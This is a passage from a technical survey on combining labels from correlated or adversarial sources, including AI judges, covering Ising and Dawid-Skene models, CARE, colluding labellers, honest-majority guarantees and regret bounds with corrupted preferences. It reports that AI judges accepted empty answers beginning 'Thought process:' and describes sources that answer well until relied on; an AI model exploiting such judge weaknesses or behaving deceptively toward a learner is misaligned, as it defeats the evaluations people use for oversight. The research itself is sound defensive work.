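Even a weighted vote can differ sharply from the rule that assumes independence. In an example from the paper's appendix, annotators 1 and 3 resemble each other and have a coupling of 4.46. Annotator 2 has couplings of −2.75 with annotator 1 and −4.82 with annotator 3. The couplings are the same for both true answers, which are equally likely. The fields for annotators 1, 2 and 3 are −1.74, 2.30 and 3.51 if the answer is no, and −2.01, 0.17 and −2.76 if it is yes. These numbers determine the probabilities of all eight patterns:

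| Votes of 1, 2, 3 | Probability if no | Probability if yes | Best rule | Rule assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.0018 | 0.3196 | yes | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.0603 | 0.0202 | no | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.0180 | 0.3796 | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.0048 | 0.0002 | no | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0428 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.9099 | 0.2342 | no | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0033 | yes | yes |
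| 1, 1, 1 | 0.0047 | 0.0001 | no | yes |

Suppose annotator 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. This pattern is 25 times as likely if the answer is no, so the probability of yes is 3.8%. The rule that assumes independence uses only each annotator's own rates, which we get by adding up rows. Annotator 1 votes no on 72.0% of items if the answer is yes and on 8.5% if it is no, which multiplies the odds of yes by 8.5. Annotator 2's yes multiplies them by 0.383/0.028 = 13.8, and annotator 3's yes by 0.255/0.980 = 0.26. Together these give odds of about 30 to 1 for yes, a probability of 96.8% instead of the correct 3.8%, even though every individual rate is accurate.

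The best weighted vote is 5.17 − 0.26·y₁ − 2.13·y₂ − 6.27·y₃, which gives −3.2 here. Annotator 2's weight is negative, although his yes taken alone is evidence for yes. When the answer is no, annotators 1 and 3 usually both vote yes, and the negative couplings then make annotator 2 more likely to vote no. His yes therefore suggests that the others voted no, which suggests that the answer is yes. Once we have seen their votes, this indirect evidence adds nothing, and his yes is then evidence for no.

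The example is extreme. The pattern occurs on only one item in 400. Over all eight patterns, the best rule is right 86.2% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the rule that assumes independence. Annotators 1 and 3 are wrong far more often than right, and the best rule amounts to reversing annotator 3's answer. A coupling of 4.46 multiplies the odds by 86. When Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the model to real AI judges, the average couplings within and between developers' model families were between 0.1 and 0.6, which multiply the odds by 1.1 to 1.8.

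### The separation theorems

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that the cost of assuming independence can persist with an unlimited number of sources, using an Ising model in which every pair has the same coupling. Code a yes as x = +1 and a no as x = −1, and let

P(x₁, …, x_m | Y = t) ∝ exp( (β_t/2m) · (x₁ + … + x_m)² ).

Squaring the total makes lopsided votes more likely without favouring either side, so each source votes yes with probability 1/2 whatever the truth. If the strength β_t is below 1, a large panel splits about evenly. If it is above 1, a majority forms on one side at random, and the average vote approaches +s or −s, where s is the positive solution of s = tanh(β_t·s). At β_t = 1.5, about 93% of the sources end up on the same side.

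Theorem 1 takes β₀ < 1 < β₁, so the sources' votes cluster when the correct answer is yes but not when it is no. Under a rule that assumes independence, the votes carry no information, so the rule always outputs the more common answer and is wrong with probability min(π, 1 − π). The best rule outputs yes when the square of the average vote is large, and its error rate falls to zero as m grows. With nine sources, β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 1.5 and π = ½, the best rule outputs yes whenever at least eight sources agree, even if they agree on no. It is right about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the rule that assumes independence.

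Sources that are no better than coin flips are an odd panel, so Theorem 2 makes every source informative. It adds a term h_t·(x₁ + … + x_m) to the exponent, which tilts the votes towards one side. The tilt is a fixed negative number when the answer is no. When the answer is yes it is c/m, with c > 0, which is just enough to make a clustered panel more likely to settle on the correct side. The probability that it does is

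p = 1/(1 + e^(−2cs)).

Each source now beats chance whether the correct answer is yes or no. The best rule's error rate still falls to zero, but the error rate of the rule that assumes independence approaches π(1 − p), provided that a panel that wrongly settles on no does so by a larger majority than the usual panel when no is correct.

One of the paper's simulations uses π = 0.7, β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 5, c = 1 and a tilt of −0.5 under no. In a large panel, each source is right about 84% of the time when the answer is no and 88% of the time when it is yes. But when the answer is yes, nearly all the sources are right together or wrong together. When they are all wrong, the rule that assumes independence counts their agreement as overwhelming evidence for no, so it fails on 0.7 × 0.12 ≈ 8.3% of items even with an unlimited panel. The best rule accounts for the roughly 16% of sources that dissent when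 the answer is no, and so treats near-unanimity for no as evidence for yes.

Software reviewers who share a method of detection might either all find a planted flaw or all miss it, while on a clean program about one in six would raise a false alarm. If none of them reported a flaw, there would be reason to suspect that they had all missed one, since a clean program is expected to draw some false alarms. But unanimous verdicts are usually the most likely to be right, and on a panel where that holds, a rule that distrusts unanimity would do great damage by overturning them.

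The theorems don't show that real judges follow either pattern. They compare two ideal rules, one that uses the true full model and one that uses each source's true error rates but wrongly multiplies them as if the sources were independent. Neither theorem covers a model fitted to a limited number of votes, and Balasubramanian and colleagues call that extension a key next step. Their fitted models did beat weighted majority votes in experiments on three real datasets.

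### Fitting the model without gold labels

Balasubramanian and colleagues estimate the fields and couplings by extending Dawid and Skene's expectation-maximisation procedure. Each refit gives an item weight γ as a yes item and 1 − γ as a no item, where γ is the current estimate of the probability that the item's true answer is yes.

The constant Z(t) makes this expensive, because it is a sum over 2^m patterns. There are 512 patterns for nine sources, a million for 20 and about 10¹⁵ for 50. The usual substitute is the *pseudo-likelihood*, which replaces the probability of a pattern with the product of each vote's probability given all the other votes:

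P(y₁ | the other votes, Y) × … × P(y_m | the other votes, Y).

Z(t) cancels from every factor, and refitting becomes a weighted logistic regression for each source, with the other sources' votes as inputs.

Pseudo-likelihood is safer for estimating parameters than for scoring items. Each vote appears in the product both as an outcome and as an input, so the score can count the same evidence several times. In the three-annotator example, the correct odds for the pattern 0, 1, 1 are 25 to 1 in favor of "no", but the pseudo-likelihood with the same correct parameters gives about 2,900 to 1. A panel of six judges has only 64 possible vote patterns, so a developer can score items with the exact probabilities even after fitting the model by pseudo-likelihood.

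With m sources there are m(m − 1)/2 couplings, so their number grows roughly with the square of m, and it doubles if each true answer has its own set. The table lists the total number of unknowns in each model, including the share of items whose answer is yes, alongside the number of free frequencies in the votes.

| Sources | Free frequencies | Dawid-Skene | Ising, shared couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
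|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| 9 | 511 | 19 | 55 | 91 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 41 | 231 | 421 |

Votes alone can't determine the three-annotator model, because it has ten unknowns and the votes supply only seven frequencies. A model with separate couplings needs at least five sources to supply enough frequencies. Even then, the solution may not be unique, and Balasubramanian and colleagues don't prove that their model has a unique solution.

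A latent-factor model with few factors needs fewer parameters. With 20 sources and two factors, it has 40 sensitivities instead of 190 pairwise couplings. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that when the sensitivities are small, the model approximates an Ising model with W_jk = λⱼ·λ_k, or the sum of such products if there are several factors. When the sensitivities are large, the approximation can fail because the factor also creates interactions among three or more sources, which pairwise couplings can't represent.

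Some ambiguities remain however much data is collected. As with the beta-binomial, the model fits the votes equally well with yes and no swapped, so an analyst has to assume, for example, that most sources are better than chance. A more serious problem is that the true answer is only one of the hidden properties that can make sources agree. The fitting procedure searches for a two-way division of the items that explains the votes well, but the votes alone don't establish that this division is between right and wrong. If most judges respond more strongly to length than to correctness, the inferred "true answer" may be whether the text is long.

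### Separating quality from shared bias

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models judges' scores as depending on a hidden quality Q and one or more hidden *confounders* C, such as verbosity. The method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the scores. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the entry for two judges is zero when their scores are unrelated once all the other scores are known. The method splits this matrix into S − L, where S has few non-zero entries and represents direct ties between particular judges, and L has low rank and represents the hidden factors Q and C.

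One version, CARE-SVD, extracts the factors from L. The factors are identifiable, up to their order and sign, if they are independent, differ in strength, and influence the judges in orthogonal patterns. By default, the method treats the strongest factor as quality. This is reasonable if the judges respond mainly to quality, but if their main shared influence is a bias, the method mistakes that bias for quality. When this is a concern, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the quality factor instead.

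The other version, CARE-Tensor, suits yes/no answers and uses S to divide the judges into three groups without direct ties between them. With one binary confounder, there are four combinations of Q and C. Given the combination, the groups are independent, so the average product of their votes is

E[X₁ ⊗ X₂ ⊗ X₃] = Σ over q, c of π_qc · μ₁(q, c) ⊗ μ₂(q, c) ⊗ μ₃(q, c),

where X₁ is the list of votes in group 1, μ₁(q, c) is its average for that combination, π_qc is the combination's share of items, and ⊗ forms all products between the lists. Under suitable conditions only one set of averages and shares fits such a three-way table, whereas a two-way table between two groups leaves an arbitrary rotation. The number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the smallest share, so a bias that affects 1% of items takes about 100 times as many items to learn as one that affects 10%. The method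 must also decide which combinations count as good quality, and it uses the strongest factor in L for this too.

Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with 11 to 20 language models as judges. CARE-Tensor beat a majority vote by 3 to 21 percentage points on all six datasets with yes/no or pairwise labels. CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three of them, scoring 54.3% against 62.6% on a set of human preferences between Reddit replies. The paper's main claim, the best accuracy on five of six datasets, relies on choosing the better version for each dataset, which a user without gold labels couldn't do. On one dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, the Dawid-Skene model scored 55.1% and a majority vote scored 70.1%. Shared bias would explain this, since the model gives more weight to judges that agree with each other, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

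The judges also graded empty answers made to look like the start of a solution. A majority vote accepted the phrase "Thought process:" 67% of the time, and CARE-Tensor never did. The majority vote accepted the word "Solution" 56% of the time, and CARE-Tensor accepted it 37% of the time. Modelling the judges' shared weakness helped, but many of the errors on "Solution" remained.

### Agreement rates as evidence of accuracy

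In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) also use agreement between pairs of sources, which they call *second-order information*. This is the probability that one model gives a certain answer when another gives a certain answer, and it can be estimated without gold labels. Their main theorems assume conditional independence, so they use agreement to infer accuracy rather than shared error. An appendix extends the theory beyond that assumption.

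For yes/no questions, two conditionally independent sources with accuracies qⱼ and q_k agree at a rate a_jk that satisfies

2a_jk − 1 = (2qⱼ − 1)(2q_k − 1).

Three sources give three such equations, which determine all three accuracies if each source is more accurate than chance. OW-L fits the accuracies to the observed agreement, then weights each source by log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the source's accuracy.

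This calculation gives wrong accuracies when sources' errors are correlated. Suppose three sources are each right 70% of the time, and only the second and third have correlated errors, with a correlation of 0.4. The first agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, while the second and third agree with each other on 75%. The equations then give the first source an accuracy of 61% and the other two 85%, so the independent source gets about a quarter of the weight of each correlated source.

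Another method, *inverse surprising popularity*, reverses a 2017 proposal by Prelec and colleagues that favours an answer when it is more popular than predicted from the votes. For yes/no questions, the inverse method simplifies to a weighted vote in which each source's weight is its average rate of agreement with the others. Ai and colleagues prove that it gives the correct answer a larger expected lead than a majority vote does, but a larger expected lead doesn't guarantee that the method is right more often. The weights of sources that beat chance lie between one half and one, which limits the harm the weighting can do, but the method also gives extra weight to sources that copy each other.

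The methods still improved on majority voting in practice. On a set of preferences between chatbot answers, four strong models from different developers reached 72.2% accuracy with majority voting and 73.7% with OW-L. Adding a weaker model from each family lowered these figures to 70.2% and 72.4%, so weighting helped even with correlation within families.

Ai and colleagues also identified the multiple-choice questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. A majority vote was right on 17.2% of these and OW-L on 24.8%, so reweighting still left about three quarters of the answers wrong.

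## What can be recovered when some sources are adversarial

The models in the previous section estimate the sources' habits from their votes, which works only if those habits are stable. An adversarial source can choose any pattern of votes, including one that makes it look reliable. Researchers therefore assume little about how adversarial sources answer and instead make assumptions about the honest ones. The results below concern a fixed dataset, with all votes collected before the analysis starts. The amount of corruption is defined as a share of that data, not as a budget that an adversary uses up over time.

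### Corrupted labels and corrupted sources

Bad labels can be scattered over all the sources or come from a few bad ones. The table compares these cases using eight sources that are initially independent and right 70% of the time, with yes and no equally common. Three eighths of their labels are then replaced with coin flips in different ways. The table gives the share of items on which the inferred answer is right, with ties broken at random.

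| Which labels are coin flips | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene, fitted to many items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Three eighths of all labels, scattered at random | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| All labels from three sources, with a separate flip for each label | 76.1% | 83.7% |
| All labels from three sources, with one shared flip per item | 66.6% | 50% |

Scattered flips reduce every source's accuracy to 62.5% but leave the errors independent, so adding sources makes up for the damage. If three sources answer independently at random, the Dawid-Skene model estimates that they are right half the time and gives them zero weight. The last row has just as many random labels, but the three sources collude. A majority vote then does worse than a single honest source, and the Dawid-Skene answers are no better than chance.

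Bad sources also distort the statistics used to find them. Eight sources form 28 pairs, and 18 of them (64%) include at least one of the three colluders, who supplied only 37.5% of the labels. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) describes this as the corruption of a whole row and column in the table of agreement rates. Methods designed for scattered errors can't handle this kind of corruption. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) notes that robust principal component analysis, a popular method of this type, tolerates a constant fraction of arbitrary entries but assumes that they are spread fairly evenly.

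Corrupted labels do more harm when the adversary can choose which ones to corrupt. Suppose nine independent sources, each correct 70% of the time, vote on every item. An adversary knows the right answers, sees all the votes, and can change any 10% of the votes. By starting with the items where the vote is closest, the adversary can cut the majority's accuracy from 90% to about 40%.

### Three colluders against five honest sources

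The 50% in the table comes from how the Dawid-Skene model is fitted, which is by searching for the error rates that make the recorded votes most probable. A convenient score for the fit is the average −log(probability) per item, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Lower is better, and a fair coin flip scores log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

In the correct description, the five honest sources are right 70% of the time and the three colluders 50% of the time. Because the model assumes conditional independence, it treats the colluders' votes as three separate coin flips, which adds 2.08 nats to the expected log loss. The honest sources' votes add 3.36 nats, slightly less than the 3.47 for five coin flips, because sources that are usually right agree a little more often than chance. The total is 5.44 nats.

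If the colluders are always right and the honest sources are guessing, the "true answer" is whatever the colluders said. Encoding that answer takes 0.69 nats, the same as one coin flip, and the colluders' three votes then add nothing. The five honest votes take another 3.47 nats, for a total of 4.16.

| Description | Colluders' votes | Honest votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sources 70% right, colluders 50% right | 2.08 | 3.36 | 5.44 |
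| Honest sources 50% right, colluders 100% right | 0.69 | 3.47 | 4.16 |

The wrong description gains 1.39 nats per item on the colluders and loses only 0.10 on the honest sources. It therefore makes each item's votes about 3.6 times as probable. After 100 items its likelihood is higher by a factor of about 10⁵⁶, and more data strengthens the mistake. A test of overall fit would hardly reveal the problem either, because the wrong description scores within 0.10 nats of the entropy of the votes, 4.06 nats, which is the best score any model could reach.

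If expectation-maximisation starts from the majority's answers, the colluders decide every answer from the second round on. The three colluders match the majority on 82% of items, while each of the five honest sources matches it on 64%. With the usual weights, the colluders then have a combined weight of 4.5 and the honest sources have 3.0.

This happens because the model measures accuracy by agreement. Two colluders could defeat the five honest sources. With three colluders, it would take 25 honest sources of the same quality to make the correct description more likely. Colluding this way requires no skill or knowledge of the right answers. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) tests this kind of collusion, with colluders who all submit the same randomly drawn label for each task.

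### Why votes can't show which side is honest

Even a model that represents collusion correctly fits the votes equally well with yes and no swapped. This is the same *sign ambiguity* as in the beta-binomial and Ising models. In the Dawid-Skene model, the swap reverses every inferred answer and changes every source's accuracy from q to 1 − q. If all sources always agree, they may all be right every time or all be wrong every time.

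When sources can collude, assuming that they are better than chance on average determines the sign but not which group to believe. Suppose that five honest sources each report the true answer with probability 0.7. Five colluders agree in advance on a random answer to treat as the truth for each item, and each reports it with probability 0.7. Two members of the same group agree on 58% of items, and members of different groups agree on 50%. Swapping the two groups leaves the distribution of votes unchanged, so no method can identify the honest group from the votes.

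Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, prove that when half the sources are honest, it can remain ambiguous which half that is, even if every source is known to be better than chance. If the honest share α is smaller, the adversaries can form more groups that look honest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, describe adversaries who copy the honest sources' ratings but shuffle which item each rating belongs to, so that about 1/α groups can look equally consistent.

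An honest majority lets a learner decide which camp to trust, but only if honest people are usually right. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, an error a majority can make without anyone lying.

### Guarantees with an honest majority

Kleindessner and Awasthi show that nearly half the sources can behave arbitrarily without preventing an analyst from estimating everyone's error rates. Their theorem requires at least m/2 + 2 honest sources out of m. An honest source has a single error probability ε below one half, which is the same for every item. The others may be more error-prone on some items than on others, and may collude perfectly. The method starts from the rate at which two sources agree:

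P(j and k agree) = 1 − εⱼ − ε_k + 2εⱼε_k + 2·Cov(εⱼ, ε_k).

The covariance is positive if both sources tend to fail on the same items. An honest source's error probability never varies, so its covariance with every other source is zero.

Requiring m/2 + 2 honest sources ensures that only one solution fits. Any two groups of that size share at least four members. The agreement rates among three of these determine their error rates, because all three have zero covariances, as in the OW-L method described earlier. Comparing any other source with one of the three then determines that source's error rate. Two groups that both pass as honest must therefore imply the same error rates.

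The algorithm follows the same logic:

1. Pick three sources, suppose that they are honest, and calculate their error rates from how often they agree.
2. Use these to calculate every other source's error rate, and then all the covariances.
3. Repeat with other triples, and keep a solution in which at least m/2 + 2 sources have covariances near zero with everyone.

The search can sample triples at random instead of covering them all. Each random triple has at least a 1/8 chance of being all honest, so 35 of them include an all-honest triple with probability at least 99%. The analyst can then infer the labels by taking a weighted vote among the sources that appear honest. With three colluders, the theorem requires seven honest sources, whereas the Dawid-Skene fit needed 25.

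The guarantee is weak for realistic amounts of data. If every measured agreement rate is within β of the true rate, and β is small enough, the estimated error rates are within C·β^(1/4) of the true ones, where C depends on how close the honest error rates may be to one half. With ten sources and 10,000 shared items, the paper's formula gives β ≈ 0.02 at 95% confidence. Even if C were 1, the bound would be 0.38, which barely narrows the range for an error rate between 0 and 0.5. Halving the bound takes 256 times as many items. The theorem shows that the estimates become accurate as the number of shared items grows, but it gives no reason to trust them on a particular dataset.

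The assumption that honest sources are uncorrelated is also demanding, because it fails if some items are harder than others for everyone. Honest sources then have non-zero covariances, as colluders do, so a method that flags correlated sources as possible colluders might identify few honest ones in a panel like Kohli's nine AI judges.

#### When few sources label the same items

Kleindessner and Awasthi's guarantee suits data in which most pairs of sources have labelled many of the same items. Ma and Olshevsky extended the approach to sparser data in 2020. They start from the equation behind OW-L. If two honest sources agree at rate a, then 2a − 1 is the product of their skills, where a source with accuracy q has skill 2q − 1. A table of these products has *rank one*, which means each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. Such a table is easy to fill in from a few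 entries unless some of them are corrupted.

Their algorithm starts with a guess at every source's skill. To update the guess for source j, it computes one estimate from each source that shares items with j, dividing the matrix entry for the pair by the other source's current skill. It discards the F highest and F lowest estimates and averages the rest, where F is an upper limit on how many bad sources any one source is compared with. It repeats this for every source until the skill estimates settle. The algorithm works on absolute values, so it determines the signs in a separate step.

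Recovery succeeds against every possible corruption within that limit if and only if the network of shared items is *(2F + 1)-robust*, meaning that for any two non-overlapping groups in the network, at least one contains a member with 2F + 1 or more links outside its own group. Even if all m sources are linked to one another, dividing them into equal halves leaves each source with only m/2 links to the other half. So 2F + 1 can't exceed m/2, and the guarantee holds only when at most about a quarter of the sources are bad.

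For large networks in which each source is linked at random to only a few others, the tolerable share of adversarial sources is about 1/(2 log log m), where m is the total number of sources. This share shrinks towards zero as m grows, but so slowly that it would still be 16% with ten billion sources.

The algorithm did better in experiments than this worst-case theory guarantees. Ma and Olshevsky added bad workers to 17 public datasets and compared the algorithm with other methods. It had the best results on 16 of them, and on several large datasets it still worked with nearly half the workers corrupted. On the remaining dataset, the supposedly normal workers were unreliable too. The algorithm wasn't always the best method on the original data, so protecting against adversaries can make results worse when none have been added.

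#### Separating the groups before choosing one

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) allows each honest source to have one error rate when the true answer is yes and another when it is no, as the full Dawid-Skene model does. The method divides the sources into two groups according to whether their agreement rates fit the pattern expected of honest sources. For yes/no questions, this requires more than four honest sources with sufficiently different error rates, but in principle the honest sources don't have to be a majority. Deciding which group is honest still takes outside information, such as one trusted source, or the assumption that most sources are honest.

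The method then merges the suspected adversaries' labels into a single extra vote instead of discarding them. In the example with three colluders, this would raise the accuracy of a plain majority vote from 66.6% to 79.3% if the grouping was right. The analysis assumes that adversaries see the items but not the honest sources' answers. Adversaries who could see those answers might imitate the honest pattern more closely.

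### Aggregating votes without a track record

All these methods need many items labelled by the same sources. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, ask what a developer can do with votes on a single item. They assume that up to k of the m sources are adversarial, and that these sources know the true answer and everyone else's votes and can coordinate. The honest sources are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way, which is a much weaker assumption than independence.

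The aggregator outputs a forecast between 0 and 1, and its loss is the distance from the true answer. Guo and Kong compare this with the loss of an ideal aggregator who sees only the honest votes and knows exactly how they relate to the truth. The difference is the *regret*, and the goal is to make it as small as possible in the worst case. If k/m is small enough, the best rule is the *truncated mean*: drop k yes votes and k no votes, and average the rest. With x yes votes, the forecast is

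(x − k)/(m − 2k),

or 0 if x is at most k, and 1 if x is at least m − k. For nine sources with k = 2, a six-to-three split for yes leaves four yeses and one no, so the forecast is 80%.

Suppose the honest sources are right 70% of the time and yes and no are equally common. If a share γ = k/m of the sources is adversarial, the worst-case regret is 0.3·(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ). With nine sources, it is 0.30 with no adversaries, 0.34 with one and 0.42 with two. At γ = 2/7 it reaches 0.50, which is no better than ignoring the votes. For any larger γ, the rule with the lowest worst-case regret ignores the votes.

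The regret of 0.30 without any adversaries equals a single source's error rate. If we know only each source's accuracy, their errors may be correlated so badly that voting has no guaranteed benefit. The result is therefore a floor on how well a developer can do without a model of dependence, and it doesn't predict how well voting usually does. It also depends on knowing k, and regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in k. If the loss is squared distance instead, and the accuracies and the share of yes items are unknown, no rule has a better worst case than always answering 50%.

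Adversaries do less harm on ordinary data. Guo and Kong trained 100 image classifiers on overlapping samples and added adversaries that always opposed the honest majority. A randomised version of the truncated mean and a plain majority vote each classified about 96% of images correctly. Most classifiers were right on most images, so even a large group of adversaries rarely overturned the majority.

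### What a trusted sample adds

When half or fewer of the sources are honest, votes can at best narrow down the possible answers. Charikar and colleagues study two ways to formalise this. In *list-decodable learning*, which dates from 2008, the algorithm outputs a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. In *semi-verified learning*, which they introduced, the algorithm also gets a trusted sample and uses it to choose among the candidates.

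A short list is possible because adversaries face a trade-off. Bad data that resemble the honest data can shift the result only slightly, while bad data that differ a lot form a separate cluster and become another entry on the list. The number of checked items needed to choose among L candidates grows only with log L.

In the example with three colluders, suppose a clustering method offers two candidate sets of answers. The colluders' answers are right 50% of the time, and the honest group's majority answers are right 84% of the time. Comparing both sets on 25 checked items identifies the better one about 99% of the time. Deciding only whether to reverse the honest group's answers takes fewer checks, and five give the right decision 97% of the time.

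#### Finding the best items with a reliable minority

Steinhardt and colleagues applied this idea to ratings in 2016. Their goal is to select the best items from a large collection when only a share α of the raters is reliable and the organiser can rate a few items personally. Their method works as follows:

1. Each rater scores a small random selection of items.
2. The algorithm fills in each rater's likely list of top items. Most pairs of raters have no items in common, so it can't compare them directly. It looks instead for a completed table with a simple overall structure, because reliable raters should all have nearly the same list.
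3. The organiser rates a few random items and scores each rater's completed list against these ratings.
4. The algorithm averages the lists that score best, up to the number of reliable raters, and selects the top items from the result.

The organiser rates the items after everyone else has finished, because adversaries who knew which items would be checked could answer honestly only on those. The same precaution matters for any system that uses checked answers to learn how much to trust each source.

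The number of checks is about 1/(βε²), where β is the share of items to select and ε is the acceptable loss in average quality, and it doesn't grow with the size of the collection. Selecting the best half with ε = 0.1 takes about 200 checks, ignoring constants and logarithms. Steinhardt and colleagues show that this is close to the minimum when α, the share of raters who are reliable, is no larger than β. The work required of each rater is far less realistic. The bound is 1/(βα³ε⁴), or about 1.3 million ratings each in the same example if a quarter of the raters are reliable. Steinhardt and colleagues say this bound is probably not optimal, but they don't prove a better one. The theorem also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors, so a trusted sample doesn't remove the need for assumptions about those raters.

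#### How small the honest minority can be

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, work out the smallest honest share that still leaves usable information in yes/no labels. Each source labels r random items out of N. A share α of the sources is honest, and each honest label is wrong independently with probability p. Nearly all the true answers are recoverable with a trusted sample if

α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

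Consider all the sources that labelled the same r items. There are 2^r possible patterns of answers. An honest source labels all r items correctly with probability (1 − p)^r, so at least α(1 − p)^r of all the reports match the correct pattern. The condition requires this share to be more than 1/2^r, the average share per pattern. At or below that threshold, the bad sources can make every pattern equally common, so that the dataset contains no information.

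The method begins by listing, for each set of r items, the patterns with more than their average share of reports. The correct pattern is always on the list, and at least one pattern is always missing, since they can't all be above average. For r = 2, the algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. For each pair of items A and B, use a missing pattern to draw conclusions. If "A yes, B no" is missing, then a yes on A implies a yes on B.
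2. Every pair gives at least one conclusion of this kind about B, starting from either a yes or a no on A. So for each item A, one of its two possible answers would determine the answers to at least half of the other items. Meister and Valiant call it the *optimistic* value and the other one the *pessimistic* value.
3. Guess that every item has its pessimistic value, and check a random sample.
4. If every check agrees with the guess, accept it for all the items. For example, 59 checks without a mismatch show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the guesses are wrong.
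5. If a check disagrees, that item has its optimistic value, which determines at least half of the others. Fill those in and repeat the procedure on the rest.

Either outcome of the checks is therefore useful. For larger r, the algorithm first converts its lists for sets of r items into lists for sets of r − 1, then r − 2, and so on, by provisionally ruling out the optimistic patterns. If a check later contradicts one of these steps, the algorithm works back up through the larger sets to find a reliable conclusion.

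| Labels per source (r) | Honest share needed, p = 0 | Honest share needed, p = 0.3 | Sources needed for 1,000 items, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 51% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 3.1% | 19% | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 10³⁰ |

The method needs roughly N^r sources because each possible set of r items must get labels from enough of them. The most striking results are therefore far from practical. The feasible case, r = 2, doesn't allow a dishonest majority when honest sources are right 70% of the time.

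The number of checks doesn't depend on N, but for the fast version of the algorithm it grows roughly as 2^(2r)/ε, where ε is the allowed share of wrong answers. For r = 5, ε = 5% and 95% confidence, that is about 60,000 checks, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Meister and Valiant also prove that a few hundred would be enough in principle, but the running time of the method used in the proof grows at least as fast as N^r.

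#### Later work on semi-verified learning

Zeng and Shen use trusted checks to remove bad sources while training a classifier. Suppose 20% of sources are honest, and each honest source is wrong about any given item at most 1% of the time. Then at least 19.8% of the votes on each item are correct, so a majority larger than 80.2% must be right and needs no check. If the majority is smaller, one check exposes at least 19.8% of the sources as wrong. The algorithm drops them and loses few honest ones. Colluders must therefore either vote correctly or be exposed. The number of checks depends on the honest share but not on the size of the dataset.

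This works only if honest sources are almost always right. The theorem requires their error rate to be below α/16, which is 1.25% when α is 20%. Sources that are right 70% of the time have an error rate of 30%, which is far too high.

More recent work concerns the accuracy of the list. Charikar and colleagues guarantee an error of about σ/√α when estimating an average of numerical data, where σ measures the spread of the honest data and α is the fraction of the data that is honest. With 10% honest data, the guaranteed error is about three standard deviations, ignoring constants and logarithms. A trusted sample used only to pick an entry from the list can't give a more accurate estimate than the best entry. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that earlier proofs could not give high accuracy even with unlimited computing time, and that the best possible accuracy for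 semi-verified learning had been posed as an open question.

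## Guarantees for learning in rounds from unreliable sources

The guarantees in the previous section apply to a fixed dataset. A deployed system keeps collecting feedback and changes in response to it, which gives bad sources two new ways to mislead it. A source can answer well for thousands of rounds, then start giving false answers once the learner relies on it. The learner's choices also determine which outputs people compare next, so a few early false labels can steer the learner away from the comparisons that would have exposed them.

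Theorists measure performance in this setting by *regret*, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best fixed choice. If the best choice is worth L* per round and the learner's choice in round t is worth L_t, then

regret = (L* − L₁) + (L* − L₂) + … + (L* − L_T).

A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T. If regret is of order √T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages 0.01 per round, and 1,000 over a million rounds averages 0.001. Most results leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so the figures below show how the terms compare but don't predict actual regret.

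### A budget for deviating from an ideal judge

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner with m sources. In each round the system produces an output, a fixed reference system produces another, and every source says which is better. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's output with probability p*_t, which depends on the difference in reward, as in Bradley-Terry. Source j prefers it with probability p_(j,t) instead. The sources may deviate in any pattern, even one that responds to everything the learner has done, as long as each of them satisfies

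|p_(j,1) − p*₁| + … + |p_(j,T) − p*_T| ≤ ω.

A budget of ω = 20 lets a source reverse 20 clear-cut judgements, or bias its judgements by 0.2 percentage points in each of 10,000 rounds. A system's value is its win rate, the probability that the ideal judge prefers its output to the reference's. Regret of 20 over 10,000 rounds therefore means the win rate was on average 0.2 percentage points below the best achievable.

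Shi and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is of order √(T/m) + ω. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of these two terms, using two simple cases:

- All sources are ideal, and one option beats the reference with probability ½ + Δ while the others win half the time. Detecting a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ² labels. T rounds supply mT labels, so a gap of 1/√(mT) can stay hidden throughout, and missing it costs T/√(mT) = √(T/m).
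- One of two options is better by ω/T, but every source flips a fair coin in every round, which keeps it within its budget. The labels then carry no information. The learner picks the worse option half the time on average and loses ω/2.

In the second case all the sources deviate in the same way, so more of them wouldn't help.

Shi and colleagues compare this with a learner that pools all labels as if they were unbiased and calculates its margins of error from random noise alone. That learner's regret can be as high as min(ω√T, T). They rely on earlier work on corrupted rewards for the decisive step of this result and don't prove that step again. The table shows the formulas' values for T = 10,000.

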